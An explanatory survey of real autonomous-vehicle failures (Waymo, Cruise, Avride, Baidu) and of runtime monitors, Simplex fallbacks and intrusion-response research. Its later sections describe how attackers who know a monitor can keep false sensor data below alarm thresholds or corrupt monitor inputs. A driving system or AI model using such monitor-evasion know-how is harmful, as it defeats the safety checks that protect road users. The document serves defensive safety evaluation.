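In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 70 km/h, so she was more than 100 metres away, roughly four times the distance the car needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded the history of her movement with each change. Without that history, it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

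The sensors therefore worked, and the failure occurred between perception and prediction. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such errors but had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and didn't detect that she was underneath. The programmed response to a side collision was to pull over, so the car drove on and dragged her about 6 metres. This injured her further, although pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition.

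### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a bad interaction between two parts of the software.

Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way, so it drove on to clear the road. The failure began in prediction and became dangerous in planning, where the rule against obstructing the bus overrode the rule to remain stopped. The obstruction rule had not caused this problem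 before the update, so testing that rule alone might not have revealed it.

The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed the increase, and between 5 and 17 November they installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars. On 2 December, the company decided to call the correction a recall.

Officials in Austin, Texas, soon doubted that the correction had worked. The city's school district listed 19 incidents in a letter, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about it, asking whether the company had stopped driving at the times the district had requested and whether it planned a recall. Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those cars may still have been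 waiting for the update. But the district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December and had refused to suspend service during school-bus hours (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a stopped bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

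Remote assistance failed here, and correcting the car's priorities couldn't have prevented that failure. The car had stopped correctly and requested help because it was uncertain, but it then gave the worker's answer more weight than its own reason for stopping. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker answered wrongly. The camera image may have been poor, or the worker may have been hurried or careless, and each cause would need a different remedy. The car could also have kept waiting as long as its cameras detected flashing red lights, whatever the worker answered.

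The incident is evidence that human advice can make an autonomous car drive worse than it would have on its own. Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, so this doesn't show that the car drove worse than people do.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. The NTSB was also reviewing cases in Austin in which vehicles drove past lowered railway barriers and the wrong way on a university campus.

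In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

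Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. The causes matter because the total number of incidents doesn't show whether the original fault persisted. Some may have come from the old conflict between rules, and others from bad advice or a failure to recognise the bus.

### A child behind a parked car

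On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) records that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to Waymo. The NTSB found from video that the car was travelling at 27 km/h (17 mph) and braked before the impact. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

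Neither agency had identified a failed step in these early accounts, and perception may not have failed. At 27 km/h, a car braking hard needs about 4 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the child appeared closer than that, no detector could have prevented the collision at that speed. Investigators would then have to ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school.

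### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h (40 mph). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood swept it into a creek. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives the car's speed as roughly 40 mph, but that figure is apparently the speed limit.

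The car had detected the water, so its perception had worked at least in part. The fault, as Waymo describes it, was the decision to slow down without stopping. But a good decision also depends on knowing the water's depth. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, quoted in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), explains that cars struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle precisely, and that water can scatter a LiDAR's light.

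A planner therefore has to weigh the harm of driving into deep water, L, against the harm of stopping when the car could have continued, c. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is better on average whenever pL is greater than c. If losing control in a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1%. In heavy rain, that could mean stopping at almost every large puddle and blocking the road.

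On the day of the accident, Waymo avoided this choice by restricting driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. Even with these restrictions, a Waymo car stalled a month later on an Atlanta street with water almost up to its headlights, and another drove a journalist through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in six cities.

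The problem returned in November, when several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo announced another pause before the storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). A pause prevents accidents in the fleet but doesn't help a car already carrying a passenger when a flash flood begins.

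### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into roadworks on motorways. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix, Arizona, passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning failure. Waymo joins the two with "and/or", so the public can't tell how many cars made each error. Engineers need to know which error occurred, because better recognition of cones wouldn't help a car that already detects them and still drives between them.

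Seven similar errors in a day also show how a fleet differs from seven human drivers. One driver's misreading of a row of cones is little help in predicting what the next driver will do, but robotaxis with the same software may all misread the same scene. An unusual layout can therefore cause repeated errors until somebody restricts the area or changes the software.

Waymo took its cars off motorways, updated their software and began returning them on 25 June. The update covered recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another active closure near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back motorway traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

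California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November after incidents at roadworks, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The department noted that the new incidents followed earlier corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended motorway driving in other states too.

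The incident with the police may not have been a failure of the June update, which improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the police were holding back traffic elsewhere, the improvement wouldn't have applied. Developers can fix the exact situation described in a recall report and still leave a closely related one unfixed.

### Lane changes with a person at the wheel

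Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas, keeps a trained operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes in which Avride's software was driving. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes video of the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead or entering their lane, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes led to one alleged minor injury.

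The operators prevented none of these 16 crashes. Avride later recalled 223 vehicles for a fault that may explain the sideways movements. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence" and with little warning, which left the operator too little time to take over. A system that alerts the operator only when its confidence is low would give no alert in such a case. The data can't show how many other crashes operators prevented, because crash reports don't include them.

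One of the reports, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a collision between an Avride car and a heavy truck. The car was moving at 11 km/h (7 mph) and began to change lanes while the truck was driving straight ahead in the next lane.

Avride attributes the fault to the control of sideways manoeuvres. Its remedy forbids some lane changes and stops others when the software identifies a possible conflict, which suggests that planning failed. The company reported that three updates between January and March 2026 had solved the problem before NHTSA opened its investigation. It recalled the vehicles only in August, after NHTSA's questions prompted a review. The recall doesn't cover the cars that hit stationary objects or failed to slow for traffic ahead, and those errors could have begun in perception.

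### When a whole fleet stops

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. A single car stopping to do this causes little trouble, but that day there were so many requests at once that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion.

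Such a delay can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars ask 20 questions a minute and hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Every car may have behaved as its designers intended, but they relied on help that was available only while few cars needed it.

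A larger stoppage in China seems to have had a different cause. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, some in heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for almost two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

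*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a contributor's article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a more detailed explanation. It claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk" response that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions, and that the emergency button and telephone in the cars brought no effective help. The explanation isn't an official finding, and the article doesn't name its source for it. But it fits the fact that many cars stopped at about the same time, which would be hard to explain by separate faults in 100 vehicles.

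If the explanation is right, the cars depended on the connection for more than advice, and losing it both stopped normal service and cut off the staff who might have moved the cars. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for one car with a broken sensor, but 100 cars stopping on main roads create another hazard. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China stopped granting robotaxi permits for several months and resumed in July. Most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers in early July.

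Remote staff can therefore give a car the wrong answer, as in Austin, or answer too late, as in San Francisco, and a broken connection can prevent any answer. Hiring more workers shortens the queue but doesn't correct a wrong answer or restore a connection. Outsiders know little about how many workers each company employs or how often those workers make mistakes. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about this use of remote staff.

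### Deliberate interference

People have also stopped robotaxis on purpose, usually by simple means. In the summer of 2023, activists opposed to the spread of robotaxis in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. Each car generally stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The activists published videos of the method.

This required no knowledge of the software and no specially designed pattern. The car correctly detected an object and stayed stopped while it was there. The tactic resembles the attacks on planning that Wan and colleagues had simulated with cardboard boxes a year earlier. Pedestrians can also stop a car by standing in front of it. Not all interference can be treated as a software problem, since protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire in June 2025.

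Interference with satellite navigation is far more common at sea and in the air than on the road. In 2017 more than 20 ships in the Black Sea received satellite positions that placed them at an airport. OpsGroup, an association of flight crews and other aviation staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Some pilots received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground, because their aircraft compared a false position with a stored map of the terrain.

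Drones often have fewer alternatives to satellite navigation than airliners do. In 2018, dozens of drones fell into the harbour during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed jamming. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam and spoof satellite signals to disrupt drone navigation. These military transmitters can affect ships and aircraft far from their intended targets.

These cases show that people send false satellite signals on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, because a small false shift aimed at one car would not be noticeable on a map of regional interference.

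None of the investigations and recall reports described here attributes a failure to an attack on a learned model, such as an altered sign, a poisoned training set or a backdoor. Researchers have fooled production cars in tests they arranged themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with stickers on a stop sign. The recorded failures came from ordinary conditions, software changes, mistaken advice and lost connections, while the confirmed interference involved cones, fire and radio signals.

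### What incident counts leave out

These records don't rule out attacks on learned models, and they aren't a sound basis for ranking companies by number of incidents. Even within a single investigation, different parties count different numbers of incidents.

| Subject | Source of the count | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing school buses | NHTSA, on opening its first investigation | 1 media report |
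| Waymo cars passing school buses | Waymo's recall report | 12 citations linked to the fault |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Austin's school district, by December 2025 | 20 |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Atlanta's school district | 6 |
| Avride crashes | NHTSA, on opening its investigation | 16 |
| Avride incidents | Avride's recall report | 21 |

Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to one fault, while the school districts counted every illegal pass they knew of. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) began with a single case because the agency had found one media report. NHTSA's summary of the Avride crashes gives a total of 16 but lists 18 report numbers, three of which appear to be versions of the same report. Avride's figure of 21 is unexplained, and may include events that NHTSA didn't count as separate crashes.

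Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The Dallas Observer reports national totals of 118 crashes involving automated driving systems in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March, but gives no mileage. The decline could reflect safer driving, less driving or reports that hadn't yet arrived.

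The conditions in which a fleet drives also matter. A million miles on dry suburban streets can't show how a car behaves in a flood, and a fleet that pauses before every storm will collect little evidence about storms. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by The Robot Report, claims that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This could be true even if the cars pass school buses illegally, because doing so rarely injures anybody. The comparison is also the company's own, and its value depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads, weather and times of day.

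US crash reports omit most of the failures in this record. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within five days and other crashes of automated vehicles every month. A car that passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't have to appear in the crash reports. Austin keeps a public record of such problems but Dallas doesn't, so a city can appear to have more incidents only because it records them.

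Regulators also depend on companies to report fully. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the crash in San Francisco left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of compliance with the crash-reporting rules (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, NHTSA, 2025). Even a complete report may be of limited use to outsiders. The published account of the Avride car and the truck omits the exact date and the street. All three Waymo recall reports described here leave the box for the cause of the defect empty, though the school-bus report explains the cause elsewhere.

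Some recall reports include the failed step but few other details. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions earlier Waymo recalls over wrong predictions of a towed vehicle's movement and over the vehicles' response to poles.

Undetected attacks are the hardest to count, and nobody has published an examination of all of Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles to look for them. If one found no attacks, investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 200 million miles, or one in about 67 million, but only if attacks occurred at random and at a constant rate. Attackers don't act at a constant rate. Once somebody publishes a method that works, as the activists did with their cones, the number of attacks can rise from zero to dozens within days.

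If a printed pattern made a car miss a stop sign and the car crossed an empty junction, there would be no crash to report. If the car hit something, the report might describe a missed sign in poor light. Investigators would probably find the pattern only if it was still there when they arrived, or if the company had kept the camera images and someone tested them for an attack.

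## Evidence that monitoring and fallback can contain a failure

A wrong output from a learned model may not cause a crash if another part of the vehicle detects the error in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when its detector misses an obstacle, and a monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the error. The car travels 7.5 metres before it starts braking, then another 15 metres while it brakes at 7.5 m/s². It stops in time for an obstacle 25 metres ahead but hits one 20 metres ahead.

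A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but raise more false alarms, so an evaluation should report how many errors a monitor detects, how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it reacts. Many evaluations leave out at least one of these figures.

### Comparing sensors and checking files

If a camera and a LiDAR cover the same stretch of road and only the LiDAR detects an object 20 metres ahead, one of them is probably wrong. Comparing their measurements works only if a single cause can't corrupt both sensors and if the measurements come from the same moment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, describes an attack that slightly delays one sensor's data so that correct measurements no longer match. The dissertation's defence, Aion, checks whether the data from different sensors keep changing together over time.

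Adding a sensor doesn't ensure that the software will use it as a check. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, agents with working LiDAR still drove badly when their cameras failed.

Tsai and colleagues measured how well software can detect a blinded sensor. They shone a laser into the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle, and trained seven classifiers to recognise the attack from data on the car's behaviour. The best one detected 89% of the attack samples. About 20% of its alarms were false, which means it wrongly flagged 22% of the normal samples.

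The team also reports a much better result, in which the monitor missed no attacks and raised false alarms on only 4% of normal samples. But they chose the alarm threshold using the same samples they tested it on, so the first figures are a better guide to performance on new data. Even at 4%, a car that checked ten samples a second would get a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove nearly all of these if the errors were independent, but it would delay detection by about half a second, as in the example. The team gives no detection delay for this monitor.

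Their second monitor checks the software itself. The QCar regularly calculates a cryptographic hash of its perception model and settings and compares it with a trusted value. The hash is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. This check detected every alteration at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s. In one timed run, the car detected the change after 0.030 seconds and restored the original files 0.002 seconds later.

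That delay may be unusually short. The car checked its files every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. An intruder who altered a file just after a check could go unnoticed for almost the whole interval, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in 5 seconds.

After detecting an alteration, the QCar switches to a backup perception module and keeps driving. In one test it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. Like a digital signature, a hash can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the trusted version, and it doesn't help against false sensor data.

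### Checking motion against physical laws

A car that was stationary a tenth of a second ago can't now be 5 metres away. Residual detectors use such physical limits, but their reliability depends on the accuracy of their predictions. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) uses machine learning to improve those predictions.

AVMon starts with a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear motion. A search program adjusts the filter's noise settings to suit the vehicle. A small neural network then predicts the filter's remaining error, for example in a sharp turn or in wind, and AVMon subtracts this from the residual. Finally, a change detector that gives more weight to recent data distinguishes a lasting change from a brief disturbance.

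| Prediction method | Average error on a circuit | Largest error on a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.77 m | 8.92 m |
| Filter with adjusted settings | 1.06 m | 6.46 m |
| Filter with adjusted settings and neural network | 0.16 m | 0.49 m |

On a straight track the plain filter was already accurate to 8 centimetres on average, so most of the improvement comes from turns.

In tests on a drone autopilot connected to a flight simulator, the monitor AVMon detected false satellite, acceleration and rotation data within 0.2 seconds on average. It detected close to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%. SAVIOR, an earlier monitor based on a Kalman filter, would have needed a false-positive rate above 30% to be as sensitive. On a ground vehicle, AVMon detected position errors of less than a metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 metres.

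The team inserted the false values directly into the software, so the tests don't show how a real receiver would respond to spoofing. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network may also predict badly in conditions absent from its training data. AVMon checks only the vehicle's own motion, so it can't detect that the camera has missed a pedestrian.

### A simple controller that can take over

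Another approach pairs a large learned model, which nobody can verify, with a much simpler system that engineers can analyse completely. The learned model drives until the simpler system detects danger and takes over. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces it to work by Seto, Sha and colleagues on control systems.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the idea to missed obstacles. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, while a separate program checks the LiDAR points for obstacles. The line between neighbouring points is nearly level on a flat road, so the program treats a steep rise as an obstacle. This rule has no learned parameters, so the positions of the laser beams determine how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. The program brakes if it detects an obstacle in the car's path that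 Apollo has missed.

The detection distance D determines the safe speed v. If L is the delay and a the deceleration, the car needs vL + v²/(2a) metres to stop, and this must not exceed D. In the simulated set-up, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds, and the program was certain to detect the back of a car from about 21 metres. The safe speed was therefore 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds it would fall to 14.4 m/s, so the car in the opening example would be driving slightly too fast.

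The simple program took 7 milliseconds on average to detect obstacles and 38 at worst, compared with 69 and 129 for Apollo's segmentation. A further check took up to 10 milliseconds. The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds is therefore too short for the worst case, even without the wait for the next scan. Correcting it for computing time alone lowers the safe speed only to about 17.4 m/s.

In simulation, the team made Apollo miss a stationary car. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start, but above it there were more collisions. The team also tried the program on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections. The team inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a split outline, and counted no obstacles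 as missed. This is encouraging, though it rests partly on the team's own judgement.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

### The cost of unnecessary braking

The simple program has no lane information, so it may brake for an object the car would safely pass. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this unnecessary braking in the CARLA simulator. They made a learned driving agent miss an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, and ran each test ten times.

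| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, but the older one also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle posed no danger. The newer one uses the learned agent's lane estimates to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane and ignore those further away. With either design, the car never finished a route that had an obstacle in its lane, partly because the test ended when the car stopped.

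Safety standards normally forbid a verified system from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that using learned lane estimates preserves the verified system's original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. Their tests also assume that the lane estimates are correct.

This assumption is weak protection against an attacker. Both outputs come from one network that uses camera and LiDAR data, so one altered scene could corrupt both. If the car wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the new design only releases the throttle, while the old one would brake. The paper correctly notes that the older guarantee didn't cover wrong lane estimates either, but the older design's indiscriminate braking could still prevent the collision.

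A better response is to send the missed obstacle to the planner so that the car can steer around it. The team tried this in nuPlan, another simulator, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner reacts before the car is so close that it has to brake.

### When a stop is the attacker's aim

The usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, which the new UN rules call a "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026, negotiators replaced the phrase "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. "Mitigated" seems more accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane still poses a considerable risk. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer but requires localization and perception, which may be what failed.

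Fallbacks can also come too late. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts whether a car can still complete its route. The paper lists 30 cases in which the fallback started but was insufficient, and 9 in which detection came late or not at all. Dense traffic often left too little room to recover. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the software checks each recovery path before the car follows it. If no path passes, the car brakes as a last resort, but according to the paper this braking lacks the assurance of a checked path.

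An attacker could block a road just by triggering the monitor. False LiDAR points that resemble an obstacle would make the Perception Simplex program brake the vehicle, even if the learned model correctly ignored them. A camera could show that the road is clear, but if camera data can override the braking, an attacker may be able to hide a real obstacle by fooling the camera.

Designers can reduce the harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. In the opening example, slowing from 15 to 10 m/s shortens the braking distance from 15 to 6.7 metres without blocking the road, and the car can collect more data before it decides whether to stop. Tests should count needless stops as well as collisions, because a monitor that always stopped the car would get a perfect score if only collisions were counted.

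### Asking a person to intervene

Some vehicles rely on a person to take over. If that person needs 5 seconds to understand the scene and take the wheel, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 metres first. The operators in Tempe and in the 16 Avride crashes didn't prevent the collisions. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the UN rules require a system that depends on a person to check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself.

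Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to make takeovers less necessary. Their system, RAIL, calculates a risk score from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3c)(1 − 0.4t)(1 − 0.3d).

Here c rises with the difference between the planned and actual curvature of the car's path, t rises as a collision gets closer, and d measures how unusual the LiDAR scan is. If R exceeds 0.3, RAIL mixes the driving policy's command with a safer one that limits steering, adds braking or caps the speed. The safer command gets more weight as the risk rises, and a person can override both. RAIL also learns from these interventions and from near misses.

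With these weights, an imminent collision alone gives R = 0.4 and triggers a response. But a complete steering fault on an empty road gives exactly 0.3, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so RAIL would respond only if another signal also rose slightly.

The team tested RAIL in the MetaDrive simulator against two attacks, each active for 5 seconds in every 30. One added false steering or acceleration to the policy's commands, and the other placed a false object 4 metres ahead in the LiDAR data. The table compares RAIL with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with HACO and HAIM, which also learn from human guidance.

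| Attack | Result | PPO | HACO | HAIM | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False commands | Reached the goal | 23% | 58% | 62% | 68% |
| False commands | Person took over | 85% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| False commands | Attack succeeded | 62% | 75% | 65% | 34% |
| False LiDAR object | Reached the goal | 49% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| False LiDAR object | Person took over | 21% | 24% | 17% | 3% |
| False LiDAR object | Attack succeeded | 23% | 29% | 20% | 11% |

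RAIL had the best result in every row, but the rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines a successful drive as one that reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and a successful attack as one that causes either. HACO's rates under false commands, 58% and 75%, add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same set of drives.

The false LiDAR object would most likely make a car stop, but the study doesn't count a needless stop as a successful attack. The false commands also enter before RAIL's safety layer, so it can still correct them. An intruder who altered the commands after that layer would bypass it. Wasif and colleagues don't report the risk score's detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, or how quickly people responded.

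Such a system can easily become too cautious. During training, RAIL receives a small penalty for changing the policy's command. When this penalty was removed in another test, the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and the share of drives that reached the goal fell from 85% to 74%, even with no attack.

### Attackers who know the monitor

A monitor that misses only 1% of random faults may miss every fault caused by an attacker who knows its weaknesses. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which is mainly about radio networks, describes Kaczmarek's proof of an upper limit on the risk from an imperfect monitor with known error rates and delays. The proof assumes that the monitor's errors are random. The paper reports no known work on Simplex designs that considers an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs.

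This omission matters for Perception Simplex, whose guarantee assumes a working LiDAR. Sato and colleagues removed more than 96% of the points in part of a scan. If those points belonged to an obstacle, both the simple program and a learned detector that depended on the same LiDAR would miss it.

Abdo and colleagues tested AVMon against an attacker who knows how it works and keeps every false reading just below the alarm threshold. The vehicle strayed less with AVMon than with SAVIOR because AVMon's better predictions allow a lower threshold. But they concede that AVMon, like a cumulative test, only slows the attacker, which leaves more time for an occasional independent check, such as a position measured by roadside equipment, to reveal the drift.

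By contrast, the laser in the QCar test and the timed attacks on RAIL followed patterns that didn't adapt to the monitor. Wasif and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work. Until someone tests these, the measured detection rates apply only to the attacks used, and the rates against an attacker who adapts may be much lower.

### What developers must demonstrate

Several standards and regulations set out the evidence developers should provide, with different ones addressing different causes of failure. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their security measures before approval. Its list of threats includes false satellite and V2X messages, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a standard attack for testing a learned model.

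ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering process for managing these risks. SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) states that it "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions". Under the standard, a developer must analyse the threats to its own vehicle, so a test with printed patches is necessary only if that analysis identifies patches as a serious risk.

The first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) was still the current one in June 2026. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) reports that a second edition was in development in December 2025. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes two companion documents then planned for early 2026. One would match the rigour of the engineering work to the level of assurance required, and the other would give guidance on cybersecurity testing.

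ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault or an attack, such as when a camera works as designed but can't distinguish a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety risks from AI in road vehicles, including those caused by gaps in training data. A stop sign missed because of snow would fall under these documents, while one missed because of an attacker's sticker falls mainly under the cybersecurity rules. The same weakness in the model may cause both errors, so developers' safety and security teams need to share test results.

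UL 4600 asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. A developer might cite the Perception Simplex guarantee to argue that a car stays safe when its perception system misses an obstacle. The developer would also have to show that the LiDAR works, that the car stays below the safe speed and that a separate safeguard prevents collisions with moving obstacles. UL 4600 lists what the argument should address but doesn't set a pass mark for safe driving.

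The UN has since taken the same approach to driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it in service (UN News, 2026). In March, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs).

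This flexibility lets developers add a new attack to their tests without waiting for an amendment, but it also allows two companies to claim the same level of safety after testing against very different attackers. An assessor would have to ask what each company's simulated attacker knew about the monitor, and whether a needless stop counted as a failure.
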